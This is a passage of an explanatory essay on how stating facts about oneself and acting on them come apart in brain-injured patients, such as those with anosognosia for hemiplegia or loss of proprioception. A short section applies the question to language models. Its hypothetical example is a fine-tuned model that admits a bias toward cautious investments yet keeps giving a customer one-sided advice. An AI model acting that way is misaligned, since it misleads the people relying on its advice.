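# Self-knowledge and self-guided action: how they come apart in people, and whether they do in trained networks

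## Knowing a fact about oneself and acting on it: how the two are told apart

Self-knowledge is what a person knows about themselves, including their character, history, abilities, and the position and state of their body. *Reportable self-knowledge* is information about oneself that one can state when asked. *Action-guiding self-information* is information about oneself that shapes what one does, whether or not one can state it. The two mostly go together, and everyday speech uses the word "knowing" for both, but brain injury can separate them. Some patients deny that an arm is paralysed yet avoid tasks that need two hands. People who have lost the sense of where their limbs are can describe their bodies well but struggle to control their limbs without looking. Researchers now look for similar gaps in language models, the programs behind chatbots.

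Psychologists test people's reports about themselves with questions and rating scales. In *The multiplicity of self* (2010), Klein and Gangi describe D.B., a 79-year-old man who could not recollect anything he had ever done after a cardiac arrest. He rated himself on a list of personality traits twice, some weeks apart. His two sets of ratings correlated at 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none), and they correlated at 0.64 with his daughter's ratings of him. Both figures were similar to those for healthy people of his age. K.R., a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, rated herself more consistently (0.86), but her ratings hardly matched her daughter's ratings of her current personality (0.31). They were closer to her daughter's description of her before the illness (0.59), which suggests that her view of herself was stable but years out of date. A good test of self-reports therefore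 checks accuracy as well as stability. Neither check shows whether D.B.'s view of himself influenced how he lived.

To test whether people act on a fact about themselves, a researcher has to watch their choices and movements, which are harder to interpret than what they say. A patient who picks the one-handed task may be taking account of a weak arm, or may simply like that task better. The choice is evidence of self-knowledge only if the patient would have chosen differently without the weakness. The experimenter therefore needs to see what the patient chooses when the weakness is irrelevant, or what people without it choose. Some measures fall near the border between report and action. Hulbig (2026), in *The neurological implications of metacognition*, distinguishes questionnaires from performance-based methods, in which people rate their confidence during a task and the researcher checks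 whether the ratings track their accuracy. A confidence rating is still a report, though it is made close to the action, whereas correcting a slip without mentioning it is behavioural evidence.

A person can state a fact about themselves and act on it, do only one of these, or do neither. A short-sighted driver who says she is short-sighted and puts on her glasses before she starts the car does both. A man who tells his friends that he always underestimates how long a job will take, then promises the next one by Friday, states the fact but does not use it. Someone walking through a crowd uses the width of their shoulders when they turn sideways at just the gaps that are too narrow, but could not state that width to within ten centimetres. A man who sleeps alone may snore for years, unable to report it and doing nothing about it.

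The man with the Friday deadline made his promise knowing he is unpunctual. That knowledge may not have affected the promise, or it may have done so but been outweighed by his wish to please a customer. An observer can tell these cases apart only by comparing his promise with the one he would have made if he had thought himself punctual. The same difficulty applies to every claim that somebody "knows but does not act".

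### Single and double dissociations

In a *dissociation*, one ability is impaired or absent while another that normally accompanies it is preserved. The scores below are invented. They are the percentage of correct answers to questions about one's own physical limits and the percentage of sensible choices in tasks where those limits matter.

| Invented scores | Questions about own limits | Choices that depend on those limits |
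|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults, average | 95 | 95 |
| Patient A | 94 | 40 |
| Patient B | 38 | 93 |
| Patient C | 95 | 75 |
| Patient D | 10 | 30 |

Suppose a clinic has seen only Patient A, who answers questions about a limit correctly but makes choices that ignore it. This single dissociation doesn't show that stating a limit and respecting it rest on different processes, because the choices may just be the harder test. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that leaves a person able to walk normally but not to run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it.

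Patient B makes that explanation much harder to defend. If choosing were merely the more demanding task, someone who fails the questions should also fail the choices, but B does not. Together, A and B form a *double dissociation*, a pair of cases in which each person lacks an ability the other keeps. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed this pattern in 1955 to remedy the weakness of single dissociations, as Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010).

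Losing different amounts of one shared resource is enough to produce the scores of patients C and D, who seem to form another such pair because C does better on the questions and D on the choices. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) imagine two patients, one who has lost 25% of some general capacity such as attention and one who has lost 70%. Performance on one task falls steadily as the loss grows. Performance on the other stays near its ceiling until about 30% is lost, then drops steeply. The mildly injured patient therefore does better on the second task than on the first, and the badly injured patient does better on the first than on the second, although they differ only in how much of the capacity they have lost.

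D scores below C on both tests, so a single resource could explain the difference between them. It could not explain why A does better on the questions and B does better on the choices, provided that losing some of the resource never improves performance. A's score on the questions would mean that A has more of it left, but B's score on the choices would mean that B has more. The argument does not depend on brain damage. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (2023) applies it to experiments on awareness, where a direct measure of what people see may rise while an indirect measure, taken from their behaviour, falls. When this happens, the two measures cannot both be rising functions of a single source of information.

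### The objection from shared machinery

Even if a double dissociation rules out a single shared resource, the two tasks may still depend on a single system. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the reverse pattern. This is a perfect double dissociation, but nobody would infer that people have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. Two tasks may share nearly all their machinery and each depend on one tiny component that the other does not use. Damage to either component can then produce an arbitrarily large difference in performance between the tasks.

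Chater then shows that opposite patterns of impairment don't require even the tiny components. People normally stand and use their dominant hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If that hand is injured, the writer can no longer write properly, but the fruit-picker can switch to the other hand. If the legs are injured, the writer can sit on a chair, but the picker can no longer pick. The injuries have opposite effects because the two tasks allow different fallbacks.

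This is the most important objection for self-knowledge. Suppose that people store each fact about themselves in a single place, and that one late step puts the fact into words while another applies it to choices. Damage to the first step would produce Patient B, and damage to the second would produce Patient A. The pair would show that saying and doing can be impaired separately at some stage, but would give no reason to believe in two separate bodies of self-knowledge.

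Computer simulations have extended the objection. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, to form English plurals and past tenses. They then damaged it in 1,065 runs, removing a random 3% of its connections each time. Some runs mostly spared irregular nouns and hurt regular verbs, and others did the reverse. These opposite results lay at the two ends of a bell curve. Malharin and colleagues made 100 simulated patients from ten networks that linked spellings to meanings, and found that random damage to a single set of connections usually hurt abstract words more, but sometimes concrete ones. They counted any imbalance between the two kinds of word as a selective deficit, which is a much looser standard than Patient A's near-normal score on one test.

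Modellers disagree about how far such results generalize. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), Bullinaria argues that a single unit in a very small network can act as a module, and that some apparent reversals come from confounding a word's regularity with its frequency. When he controlled for these effects, damaging a network without separate modules produced only single dissociations, except that common irregular words and rare regular ones could still dissociate in both directions.

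Davies agrees with the critics that a double dissociation does not logically entail separate systems, but he argues that no evidence logically entails an explanatory theory. Researchers who study patients, like other scientists, use inference to the best explanation. They prefer the theory that would best account for everything known so far, and they keep its rivals in view. A double dissociation only has to shift the balance of support between theories. Chater's position is closer to this than his title suggests, since he allows that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it. Davies's reply answers the charge that the reasoning is a fallacy, but it means researchers have to weigh shared machinery, fallback strategies and chance for each pair of patients.

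### What one patient can establish

One well-studied person can overturn a general claim. In the 1960s, the standard theory held that new memories pass through short-term memory on their way to long-term storage, so nobody could lose short-term memory and still form long-term memories. Then Elizabeth Warrington told her colleague Shallice about K.F., who after a head injury could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Davies reports that Shallice called this theoretically impossible, but the case overturned the theory. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, describe a later case, H.B. Researchers had proposed that trouble with handling speech sounds causes trouble with reading made-up words, because patients so often have both. H.B. was severely impaired with speech sounds but read made-up words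 as fast and as accurately as healthy people. By the same reasoning, one solid case of a person acting on a fact about themselves that they cannot state would refute the claim that people must be able to report such a fact before it can guide their actions.

"Solid" asks a good deal. Nickels and colleagues want the result repeated, to exclude a bad day or an unusual strategy for getting through the test. The statistics are also unkind to single cases. To compare one patient with a small group of healthy people, researchers use

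t = (x − m) / (s × √((n + 1)/n)),

where x is the patient's score, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the healthy group, and n is its size. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, work through the example of D.F., a much-studied patient whose brain damage left her unable to recognise shapes by sight. The test concerned an illusion in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. D.F.'s susceptibility to it, when she had only sight to judge size by, was 1.75 standard deviations below the average of 28 healthy people. By the formula, about 4.8% of healthy people would score lower still, and the uncertainty runs from about 1% to 12%. Testing a thousand more healthy people would make the estimate more exact, but D.F. would still be only about as unusual as she is. A real deficit can easily go undetected in this way.

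Judging whether the gap between a patient's two test scores is unusual requires the correlation r between the tests in the comparison group. Rittmo and McIntosh divide the difference between the patient's standardised scores by √(2 − 2r). A difference of 1.5 standard deviations gives about 1.1 if the tests are uncorrelated, which is unremarkable, and about 3.4 if they correlate at 0.9. A mismatch between what someone says and what they do is therefore more striking when people's scores on those particular tests normally agree closely.

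A single case cannot show how common a pattern is or test a prediction that two impairments should rise and fall together across patients. We can draw conclusions about healthy minds from one case only if we assume that all healthy minds share the same basic layout and that the injury removed something without adding anything new. And since doctors write up the surprising patients and pass over the rest, the published record may overrepresent the extremes of Juola and Plunkett's bell curve.

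### Language models

A language model is a large artificial neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one small piece at a time. Its units are joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called *weights*. Each unit combines the signals that reach it, multiplied by the weights, and passes on a value called an *activation*, which changes with the input. *Training* sets the weights. The network makes a prediction, then a procedure measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, and this repeats a huge number of times. Every example changes the same weights, so learning one thing alters others. In Bullinaria's small reading network, practice on "dint" improved the pronunciation of "tint", while practice on "pint" made it worse. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of examples, which developers use to give a finished model a certain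 manner or skill. After that, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model.

Researchers ask whether models act on what they say about themselves because a model can state that its developers trained it, and even describe how, without that knowledge affecting its choices. The text it learned from contains many accounts of how such models are made, and it can repeat one using only general knowledge of the subject. Training shapes the model's choices through its weights, whether or not the model can say anything about it. For example, a model fine-tuned to recommend cautious investments may do so without being able to say that it leans that way. Or it may correctly say that its training made it cautious, then give a customer who wants a balanced view the same one-sided advice, without correcting for the bias it has just described.

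## Patients who deny their paralysis

A stroke in the right half of the brain can paralyse the left side of the body. Some patients insist that their left arm still works, and say they can clap, tie a knot or climb stairs. When a doctor asks them to raise the arm and it doesn't move, they may say that they did raise it, or blame a sprain. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski named the disorder *anosognosia* in 1914, from Greek words for not knowing of an illness. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* is the failure to acknowledge paralysis of one side of the body after brain damage. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, recount that Babinski ruled out pretence and set aside patients with dementia, who might overlook any disability. The remaining patients can be sensible about other things, and some complain of back pain or a hernia while denying that half their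 body is paralysed.

Some patients who deny that their arm is paralysed still make allowances for it in what they do, which suggests that they haven't simply lost a piece of self-knowledge. They resemble the invented Patient B, who failed the questions but made sensible choices. Others plan movements as if the arm were healthy, so their words and plans agree, but both are wrong.

### How often it occurs, and how doctors find it

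Estimates of how many patients deny their paralysis after right-sided brain damage range from 15% to 54%, depending on the testing method (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025, *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*). Hulbig gives 10–18% for people with weakness on one side soon after a stroke. Timing explains part of the variation, since the disorder is most common in the first days and usually fades within weeks. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* cites research that found it reversible within three months.

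Doctors usually test for this denial with an interview scored from 0 to 3. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked about their health in general, and 1 if they mention it only when asked about the strength of their limbs. They score 2 if they admit it only after the doctor demonstrates it, and 3 if they still don't admit it. Beccherle and colleagues point out that an aware patient in severe pain may talk about the pain instead and get the wrong score. Patients who repeat the same interview may also learn the expected answers without believing them.

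Interviews also miss people who have lost the ability to use language, as often happens after damage to the left half of the brain. Beccherle and colleagues report that 40% of 33 patients with left-sided damage showed signs of anosognosia on a test that used drawings. The disorder is therefore known as a right-hemisphere problem partly because many patients with left-sided damage could not answer questions. Most of the experiments described below tested only people with right-sided damage, so their results may not hold for other patients.

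### Claiming to have moved

Antoniello and Gottesman (2019), in *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, examined 29 patients with anosognosia between one hour and one week after a right-sided stroke. The examiner held up a hand on the patient's right, said "Grab my hand with your left hand", then asked, "Did you do it?" Thirteen patients correctly said no, nine claimed to have done it, and seven gave no usable answer. When the examiner asked 24 of them to lift both arms, 12 claimed the left arm had gone up.

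The claims were often weak or inconsistent. Only two of the nine patients who said they had grabbed the hand described what the movement felt like, and two others withdrew the claim when the examiner challenged it. Ten patients who had claimed a movement in either task were retested on a later day, and six gave a different answer.

Within a week, 15 of the 22 patients whom the researchers could re-examine acknowledged their paralysis, but four of those 15 still said that the arm had moved when they tried to move it. At the first visit, many patients had shown the opposite combination, admitting that the attempt had failed but still denying the paralysis. A patient can therefore know and report that the arm is paralysed without knowing that it just failed to move, or the reverse. Only four patients showed the first combination, and patients in the first days after a stroke are often drowsy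 or confused, so some of the contradictions may reflect wandering attention. Antoniello and Gottesman suspect that many of the claims of movement are *confabulation*, a false account given sincerely, rather than reports of a felt movement.

### How a brain could miss that an arm did not move

The most influential explanation comes from theories of how healthy people control their movements. It breaks the raising of an arm into five steps.

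1. The person forms an intention to raise the arm.
2. The brain sends a command to the muscles.
3. From a copy of that command, the brain predicts how the arm will feel and where it will be.
4. Feedback about what the arm actually did arrives from the skin, muscles, joints and eyes.
5. The *comparator*, the proposed brain process that checks the predicted result of a movement against feedback, registers a match or a mismatch. A mismatch makes the person aware that the movement went wrong.

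On this account, people's experience of moving comes largely from the prediction, and they notice the feedback mainly when it disagrees.

Two explanations of anosognosia place the fault at different steps. The neurologist Kenneth Heilman places it at the first step, the intention to move. If the patient never forms that intention, the brain predicts no movement, and even an intact comparator has no prediction to check against the motionless arm. Anna Berti and her colleagues place the fault at the last step, the comparison. The patient intends the movement and the brain predicts it, but the damaged comparator doesn't detect the mismatch. The prediction goes uncorrected, and the patient feels that the arm has moved.

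The two views disagree about whether patients try to move the arm. Recordings from muscles near the shoulder have not settled this, because one study found no activity during a patient's supposed attempt to reach and others found some. Antoniello and Gottesman looked for a cruder sign, the forward lean of the trunk that people with a weak arm use to help them reach. They saw it in 10 of 29 patients. A lack of intention therefore cannot explain every case, though some of the other 19 may have tried without visibly leaning.

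An experiment with a rubber hand supports Berti's view. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers hid each patient's paralysed arm and placed a lifelike rubber one where it seemed to belong to the patient. They either asked the patient to raise the arm or said that an examiner would lift it. The rubber hand sometimes moved and sometimes stayed still, and the patient had to say which. Patients with anosognosia judged this accurately, except that they often reported movement in a motionless hand when they had meant to move it themselves, apparently because their intention outweighed what they saw.

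Antoniello and Gottesman object that a false feeling of movement cannot be the basis of the whole disorder. If it were, more than 31% of their patients should have claimed to have grabbed the hand, the claims should have been steadier, and they should have stopped once the patient admitted the paralysis. In *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018) suggest that the comparator, the check on ongoing movements, has failed only in people who claim to have moved. People who deny the paralysis but admit failure once they try may instead remember having two working arms and not have revised that belief. This two-part account fits the acute cases better than a single fault would.

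### Straight lines that bend

The brain's programme for moving a paralysed hand produces no movement in that hand, but it may affect the other one. Healthy people find it hard to draw straight lines with one hand while drawing circles with the other, and the lines bulge into ovals. Garbarini and Pia (2013), in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, argue that this interference arises between the brain's programmes for the two movements and does not require both hands to move. If they are right, a bend in the lines drawn by the healthy hand is evidence that the brain has a programme for moving the paralysed one.

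Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, tested this in three patients with anosognosia, five patients who were just as paralysed in the left arm but knew it, and ten healthy people aged 60 to 80. They also tested two patients with *motor neglect*, who hardly use one arm although it has normal strength. Everyone wore a blindfold and drew vertical lines on a tablet computer with the right hand, in six 12-second trials for each of three conditions. In the first condition they only drew the lines. In the second they also had to draw circles with the left hand, and in the third they imagined drawing the circles instead. The researchers measured how far the right hand strayed from a straight vertical line.

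| Group | Could the left hand move? | Did they believe it was drawing? | Did the right hand's lines bend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people (10) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anosognosia (3) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aware of paralysis (5) | No | No | No |
| Motor neglect (2) | Yes | Not tested | No |

The lines drawn by the patients with anosognosia became significantly more oval when they tried to draw circles (p = 0.004), as did those of the healthy people (p = 0.001), but those of the aware patients did not (p = 0.9). After each trial, participants rated how well each hand had drawn, from 0 for no drawing to 4 for very good. The three patients with anosognosia gave their motionless left hand 3, 4 and 4, while all five aware patients gave theirs 0.

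Beccherle and colleagues describe the paralysed hand's movement in this task as merely imagined, but the third condition counts against that. Imagining the circles did not significantly bend the lines in any group, although one patient with anosognosia came close (p = 0.06). The patients with anosognosia seem instead to have planned a real movement that the arm could not carry out. The two patients with motor neglect could have drawn the circles with their left hands, but they tend not to use those hands in two-handed tasks, and their lines stayed straight. Planning the movement apparently bends the lines, whether or not the hand can carry it out.

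The patients who said that the paralysed hand was drawing also planned to draw with it, while those who said it was paralysed showed no sign of such a plan. If the false belief had affected only what patients said, and the part of the brain that controls movement had registered the paralysis, their lines should have stayed as straight as those of the aware patients. There was therefore no simple split between belief and action, since the false belief and the motor planning matched each other but not the actual state of the arm.

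It is less clear whether the plan or the belief came first. Perhaps the patients planned the movement because they believed that the arm worked. Or perhaps the plan produced a prediction of movement, no mismatch corrected it, and the belief followed. Garbarini and colleagues say that their results are consistent with the second possibility but do not demonstrate it. They also describe an earlier experiment with amputees who vividly felt themselves move a missing arm. Their lines bent too, but they knew that the arm was gone. So a plan, even with a feeling of movement, is not enough to create the false belief, and something must also keep the patient from correcting it.

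The aware patients may have made no plan because they saw no point in trying, or because their movement systems had learned over several weeks that the arm no longer responded. Time alone cannot be the reason, since the aware patients were between 25 and 60 days past their strokes and the patients with anosognosia between 28 and 62.

The experiment included only three such patients, so it cannot show how common their pattern is. It found no significant difference between them and healthy people (p = 0.8), but this does not prove that their lines bent equally far. The evidence for the effect is stronger because it was significant in each of the three patients separately. All three also approached everyday two-handed tasks as though both hands worked, so the study does not show whether the lines would bend in patients who deny the paralysis but make allowances for it.

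### Patients whose actions allow for the paralysis

*Implicit awareness* is knowledge of a deficit that a patient shows in behaviour while verbally denying the deficit. Antoniello and Gottesman saw this at the bedside in seven of their 29 patients. When asked to grab the examiner's hand with their left hand, these patients reached across with the right. They then either carried the limp left hand towards the examiner's hand or pulled the examiner's hand over to it, all while denying that their left arm was weak.

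Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, looked for mismatches between what 30 people with right-sided brain damage said they could do and how they acted. The patients rated their ability to do everyday tasks, and the researchers watched them carry out tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. A patient who claims full ability but starts a task with one hand shows implicit awareness of the weakness. A patient may also admit the weakness but start as if both hands were available. Ratings and behaviour could differ, and Moro and colleagues count the result as a double dissociation. According to Antoniello and Gottesman, 25% of the patients showed implicit knowledge of their weakness. Feedback also seemed to affect the ratings and the behaviour differently.

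Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala (2018) later reported counts for both kinds of mismatch in *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*. They showed patients 16 pairs of drawings, each with a one-handed task, such as combing one's hair, and a two-handed task, such as folding a sheet, and asked which would be easier for them at present. Healthy volunteers chose from the same pairs twice, once as they were and once pretending that one arm was paralysed. The difference between their two sets of choices showed how much each choice should depend on having a paralysed arm. A test of self-information that guides action needs this comparison.

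Of the 71 patients analysed, 18 seemed unaware of their weakness in both their ratings and their choices, 15 only in their ratings, and four only in their choices. Patients who failed the choice test averaged 236 points, close to the healthy people's average of 241, while patients who passed averaged 387. Those who failed evidently understood the tasks and chose as if both arms worked.

These figures weakly support a mismatch in both directions. Choosing the easier of two drawings is closer to a report than to an action, even though the question doesn't mention paralysis. Scores on the two tests were only moderately correlated (0.48, ignoring the sign), so some patients would fall on opposite sides of the two cut-offs even if both tests were imperfect measures of the same thing. That alone may explain the group of four.

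Moro and colleagues took both the report and the action from a single task, so they didn't have to compare two different tests. They showed 12 patients with anosognosia five objects, including a tea tray with six glasses, a basin and an umbrella, and asked how many hands they would use to lift each one and hold it level. The patients said two, and then had to pick the object up. A person lifting a tray with one hand has to hold it near the middle, but when using two hands will put the right hand at the right edge. The researchers recorded where the right hand landed, from 0% at the right edge to 50% at the centre, and took an average above 25% as a sign of implicit awareness.

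Five of the 12 patients passed this mark, with averages between 25% and 40%. They had said they would use two hands, but they gripped the objects in a way that made one hand sufficient. Two others gripped every object at the extreme right edge. The remaining five moved towards the centre only for the umbrella and a long wooden rod, perhaps because the length of these objects drew their attention leftwards. A tendency to ignore the left side of space does not explain the grips at the edge, because five patients who had this tendency but knew they were paralysed gripped near the centre. However, the patients with and without implicit awareness were not clearly separated. One of the five with implicit awareness averaged 25.2%, and the difference between that patient and those without it was not quite significant (p = 0.067).

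One man, P.S., appeared to show the reverse pattern. He acknowledged his paralysis almost completely in a long interview, scoring 1 out of 23 for unawareness, yet his right hand landed on average 9% of the way along the objects. Moro and colleagues treat him as a case of preserved verbal awareness without implicit awareness. But when they asked how many hands he would use for these objects, he said two every time. He acknowledged his paralysis in general but did not take it into account for particular objects, either in his answers or in his grip. He is therefore a less clear example of knowing without acting than his interview score suggests.

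The same 12 patients also took a test for *emergent awareness*, in which a person denies a deficit but admits it when asked to perform an action or while trying it. They judged their ability before, during and after attempts to clap, tie a knot, close a coffee pot, deal cards and cut paper. Awareness improved markedly in three patients. As soon as the researchers asked her to begin, one of the three realised that she could not do most of the tasks. The number three means little, because the researchers set the cut-off at the top quarter of the group's scores, and a quarter of 12 patients is three.

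Patients who did well on the grip test tended to do badly on this one, with a correlation of −0.68. The two who had gripped every object at the edge were both among the three with emergent awareness. One possible reason is that a person who tries to use both hands fails conspicuously and may learn from it, while someone who makes do with one hand has less failure to notice. The sample is too small to settle this, but the result is some evidence against treating implicit awareness as a step towards admitting the paralysis.

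### Denial, lost sensation and the insula

If some patients act on knowledge that they deny having, they may be keeping it from themselves. In the 1950s Weinstein and Kahn argued that anosognosia is a motivated defence, found in people who had been perfectionists or had regarded illness as weakness before the stroke. This explains why a patient might avoid talking about the arm while admitting to other complaints. Beccherle and colleagues describe a suggestive case in which researchers told a patient that an injection would paralyse his left arm for a few minutes, but injected only salt water. Afterwards he reported that the arm was not moving. When they did the same with his healthy right arm, he did not believe it was paralysed. Perhaps he could admit the paralysis of his left arm once he had an unthreatening explanation for it. But the researchers had also changed what he expected the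 arm to do, so the comparator theory can explain the case too.

A wish to avoid distress does not easily explain why denial is so much more common after right-sided brain damage than after left-sided damage, even allowing for the patients whom interviews miss, because losing the use of the right arm is no less distressing for most people. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* raises the possibility that the right half of the brain generally works less consciously than the left, so people tend to be unaware of what goes wrong in it. Studies have also found depression in people with anosognosia, so denial does not reliably protect patients from distress. In another experiment that Beccherle and colleagues describe, telling patients that they were doing badly at a task improved their awareness of the paralysis, while praise had no effect. If denial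 protected patients from bad news, we might expect criticism to strengthen it.

A much older explanation is that patients cannot feel the arm and so do not notice that it isn't moving. In one version, people never perceive a loss of sensation directly but have to infer it by observing themselves, which is hard if their thinking is also impaired. Sensory loss probably contributes in many cases, and 93% of Antoniello and Gottesman's patients had some. But one of Garbarini's three patients with anosognosia had normal touch and *proprioception*, the sense of the position and movement of one's limbs, while two of the patients who knew about their paralysis had clear losses of both. Sensory loss is therefore not necessary for the disorder or enough to cause it.

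In *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010) propose that information about the paralysis reaches the brain but never becomes part of the patient's conscious view of themselves. They tested 14 people with right-sided brain damage and left-sided paralysis, seven of whom had anosognosia. Each patient heard short unfinished sentences and had to suppress the word that came automatically to mind. The sentences were about disability, other unpleasant subjects or neutral subjects. The patients also rated how far each sentence applied to them. Those with anosognosia said the sentences about disability did not apply. Yet, compared with the aware patients, they were slowed down more by these sentences than by other unpleasant ones. Six of the seven showed this mismatch individually.

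The comparison with other unpleasant sentences makes it unlikely that negative subjects in general caused the delay, but it does not exclude every alternative. Doctors may have spent days contradicting these patients about their arms, which could make the subject disturbing even to someone with no hidden knowledge of being paralysed. A delay in producing a word is also very different from using a fact to guide an action. Moro's patients who moved their grip to the middle of the tray are better evidence that knowledge of the paralysis can guide action.

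Fotopoulou and colleagues compared brain scans and found that the patients with anosognosia differed from the aware patients mainly in damage to the front of the *insula*, a fold of cortex deep inside each half of the brain, and to regions connected with emotion and movement. They suggest that the insula normally represents signals from the body a second time, in a form that carries personal and emotional significance. Without this step, information about the paralysis could still interfere with a task but would not lead the patient to think "this is happening to me". Their proposal resembles the shared-machinery objection to double dissociations, with the damage confined to *readout*, the step that makes information inside a system available to its reports.

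The anatomical evidence is not yet enough to choose between the theories. Bottini and colleagues contrast two studies from 2005, one linking anosognosia to the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, and the other to the back of the insula. Garbarini's three patients all had damage at the back of the insula, and only one had it at the front as well. Bottini and colleagues also report evidence for a fault in monitoring. A weak electric current applied over one patient's right premotor cortex temporarily relieved the anosognosia when the patient attempted a movement with open eyes, but not when the patient's eyes were closed or when the patient judged actions without attempting them. This would be expected if the current improved the comparison of an intended movement with visible feedback.

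Failed readout cannot fully explain the denial in Garbarini's patients, because their planning took no account of the paralysis. If they had stored the fact intact and only been unable to report it, they should have stopped planning movements of the left hand, as the aware patients seem to have done. Failed readout is more plausible for people who reach for the middle of the tray. "Anosognosia" probably covers several disorders, as Antoniello and Gottesman also conclude from the variety of their patients.

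### Seeing the paralysis from outside

Some patients who cannot recognise their own paralysis readily recognise it in somebody else and know what it prevents that person from doing. Moro and colleagues asked 11 of their patients whether they could do ten activities, such as dressing, driving and hammering in a nail. Ten to fifteen minutes later they asked the same questions about another paralysed patient of similar age, who sat in front of them in a wheelchair. Three patients wrongly said they could do between six and ten of the activities themselves but made no mistakes about the other person. None of the 11 was wrong only about the other person.

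Doctors can also ask about the paralysis from another person's point of view. They may ask "If I were in your present state, how well would I be able to tie a knot?", or tell patients that the doctors believe the arm is paralysed and ask whether they agree. Beccherle and colleagues report that some patients become aware of their deficit when they take another person's perspective. Patients with anosognosia can generally work out what a scene looks like from someone else's position. They have more trouble working out what another person thinks, especially about paralysis, but the change of viewpoint still seems to help some of them.

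A woman with severe anosognosia regained awareness of her paralysis after watching herself on video. Moro and colleagues take this as a sign that observing oneself from outside differs from observing one's own body directly. One reason, on the comparator account, is that patients who try to lift an arm while looking down at it strongly predict movement, and this prediction competes with what they see. When they watch a recording, they are not trying to move, so they make no such prediction. Similarly, patients judged the rubber hand accurately when they had not intended to move it. Patients who hear the question and see the failed attempt from a bystander's position may also be able to use the knowledge they already apply to other people.

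This is a single case, and the disorder often disappears by itself. To show that the video caused the improvement, researchers would need to compare patients who watch themselves with similar patients who do not, starting at the same time after the stroke. Moro and colleagues nevertheless suggest mirrors and video as a possible treatment, especially for patients who recognise paralysis in others.

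## Body image and body schema

The patients who insisted that both arms worked but gripped a tray near its middle had information about their bodies that guided their hands but was missing from what they said. Healthy people also rely on such information, for example about arm length when they reach for a light switch. Researchers often explain this by distinguishing two representations of the body. The *body image* is what a person perceives, knows and believes about their own body. The *body schema* is the representation that the brain uses to plan and control movement, mostly without the person's awareness.

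The neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes made the word "schema" influential in 1911, in work on patients whose brain damage had disturbed their bodily sensations. Haggard and Wolpert, in *Disorders of Body Scheme*, quote their view that the brain holds "organised models of ourselves", which it updates with every movement. Dijkerman (2017) notes in *On Feeling and Reaching* that Head and Holmes proposed three representations: one of posture, one of the skin's surface and a separate body image. The two-part division into body image and body schema owes most to the French physiologist Jacques Paillard, who from 1980 drew on vision research that separated recognising an object from locating it, and later from reaching for it. Paillard came to contrast knowing where a body part is with knowing how to get there.

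Paillard distinguished body schema from body image only by what the brain uses the information for. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher also used consciousness as a criterion, holding that the schema works automatically and can never become conscious as such. De Vignemont (2009), in *Body schema and body image*, shows that researchers who use these two terms often rely on different criteria. The choice of criterion matters mainly when people control their movements consciously, as one man has had to do for most of his life.

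### Learning to move by looking

Ian Waterman, whom researchers call IW, fell ill at 19 and lost all touch and proprioception below the neck. The illness had destroyed the large nerve fibres that carry these sensations to the brain, a condition called *peripheral deafferentation*. He could still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves that carry commands to his muscles were unharmed. He was not paralysed, but at first he could not control his movements because he could not tell what his limbs were doing.

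IW needed many months to learn to control his movements and walk. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* describes how he taught himself over several years by watching his limbs and thinking about each movement. The neurologist Jonathan Cole recalls in OUPblog's *Movement without touch* that IW had walked to the clinic when they first met in the mid-1980s. IW still has to plan and attend to every action, even sitting. When he cannot see a limb, he imagines where it should be. According to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, a head cold is enough to send him to bed, because he can't move if he can't think. Haggard and Wolpert add that he finds it hard to do something else while moving.

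Gallagher and Cole concluded in 1995 that IW uses his body image to perform many of the functions of a body schema that he has largely lost. If so, reportable self-knowledge can take over the control of movement, though slowly and with a great deal of attention. IW still knew stored facts about his body, such as the length of his arms, but he also needed current information about where his arms were. He had lost the constant sense of their position and used sight instead.

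De Vignemont therefore denies that IW lacks a body schema. She argues that nobody says blind people lack one, though they guide their movements by proprioception without sight. People like IW guide theirs by sight without proprioception. She compares them to drivers who concentrate hard at first and later drive without thinking about it, and says that their movements have become automatic enough for them to talk at the same time. This is hard to reconcile with IW's trouble moving when he has a head cold. Haggard and Wolpert draw the opposite conclusion from comparing IW with blind people. Blind people move accurately without the attention IW needs, which suggests that proprioception updates the schema automatically and sight may not.

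### IW and KS

A woman known as KS has never felt touch or the position of her body, so if sight can supply an automatic body schema, she is the person most likely to have one. In *Perception of body shape and size without touch or proprioception*, Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021) compared KS, then 40, with IW, then 66, and compared each of them with seven healthy people of similar age.

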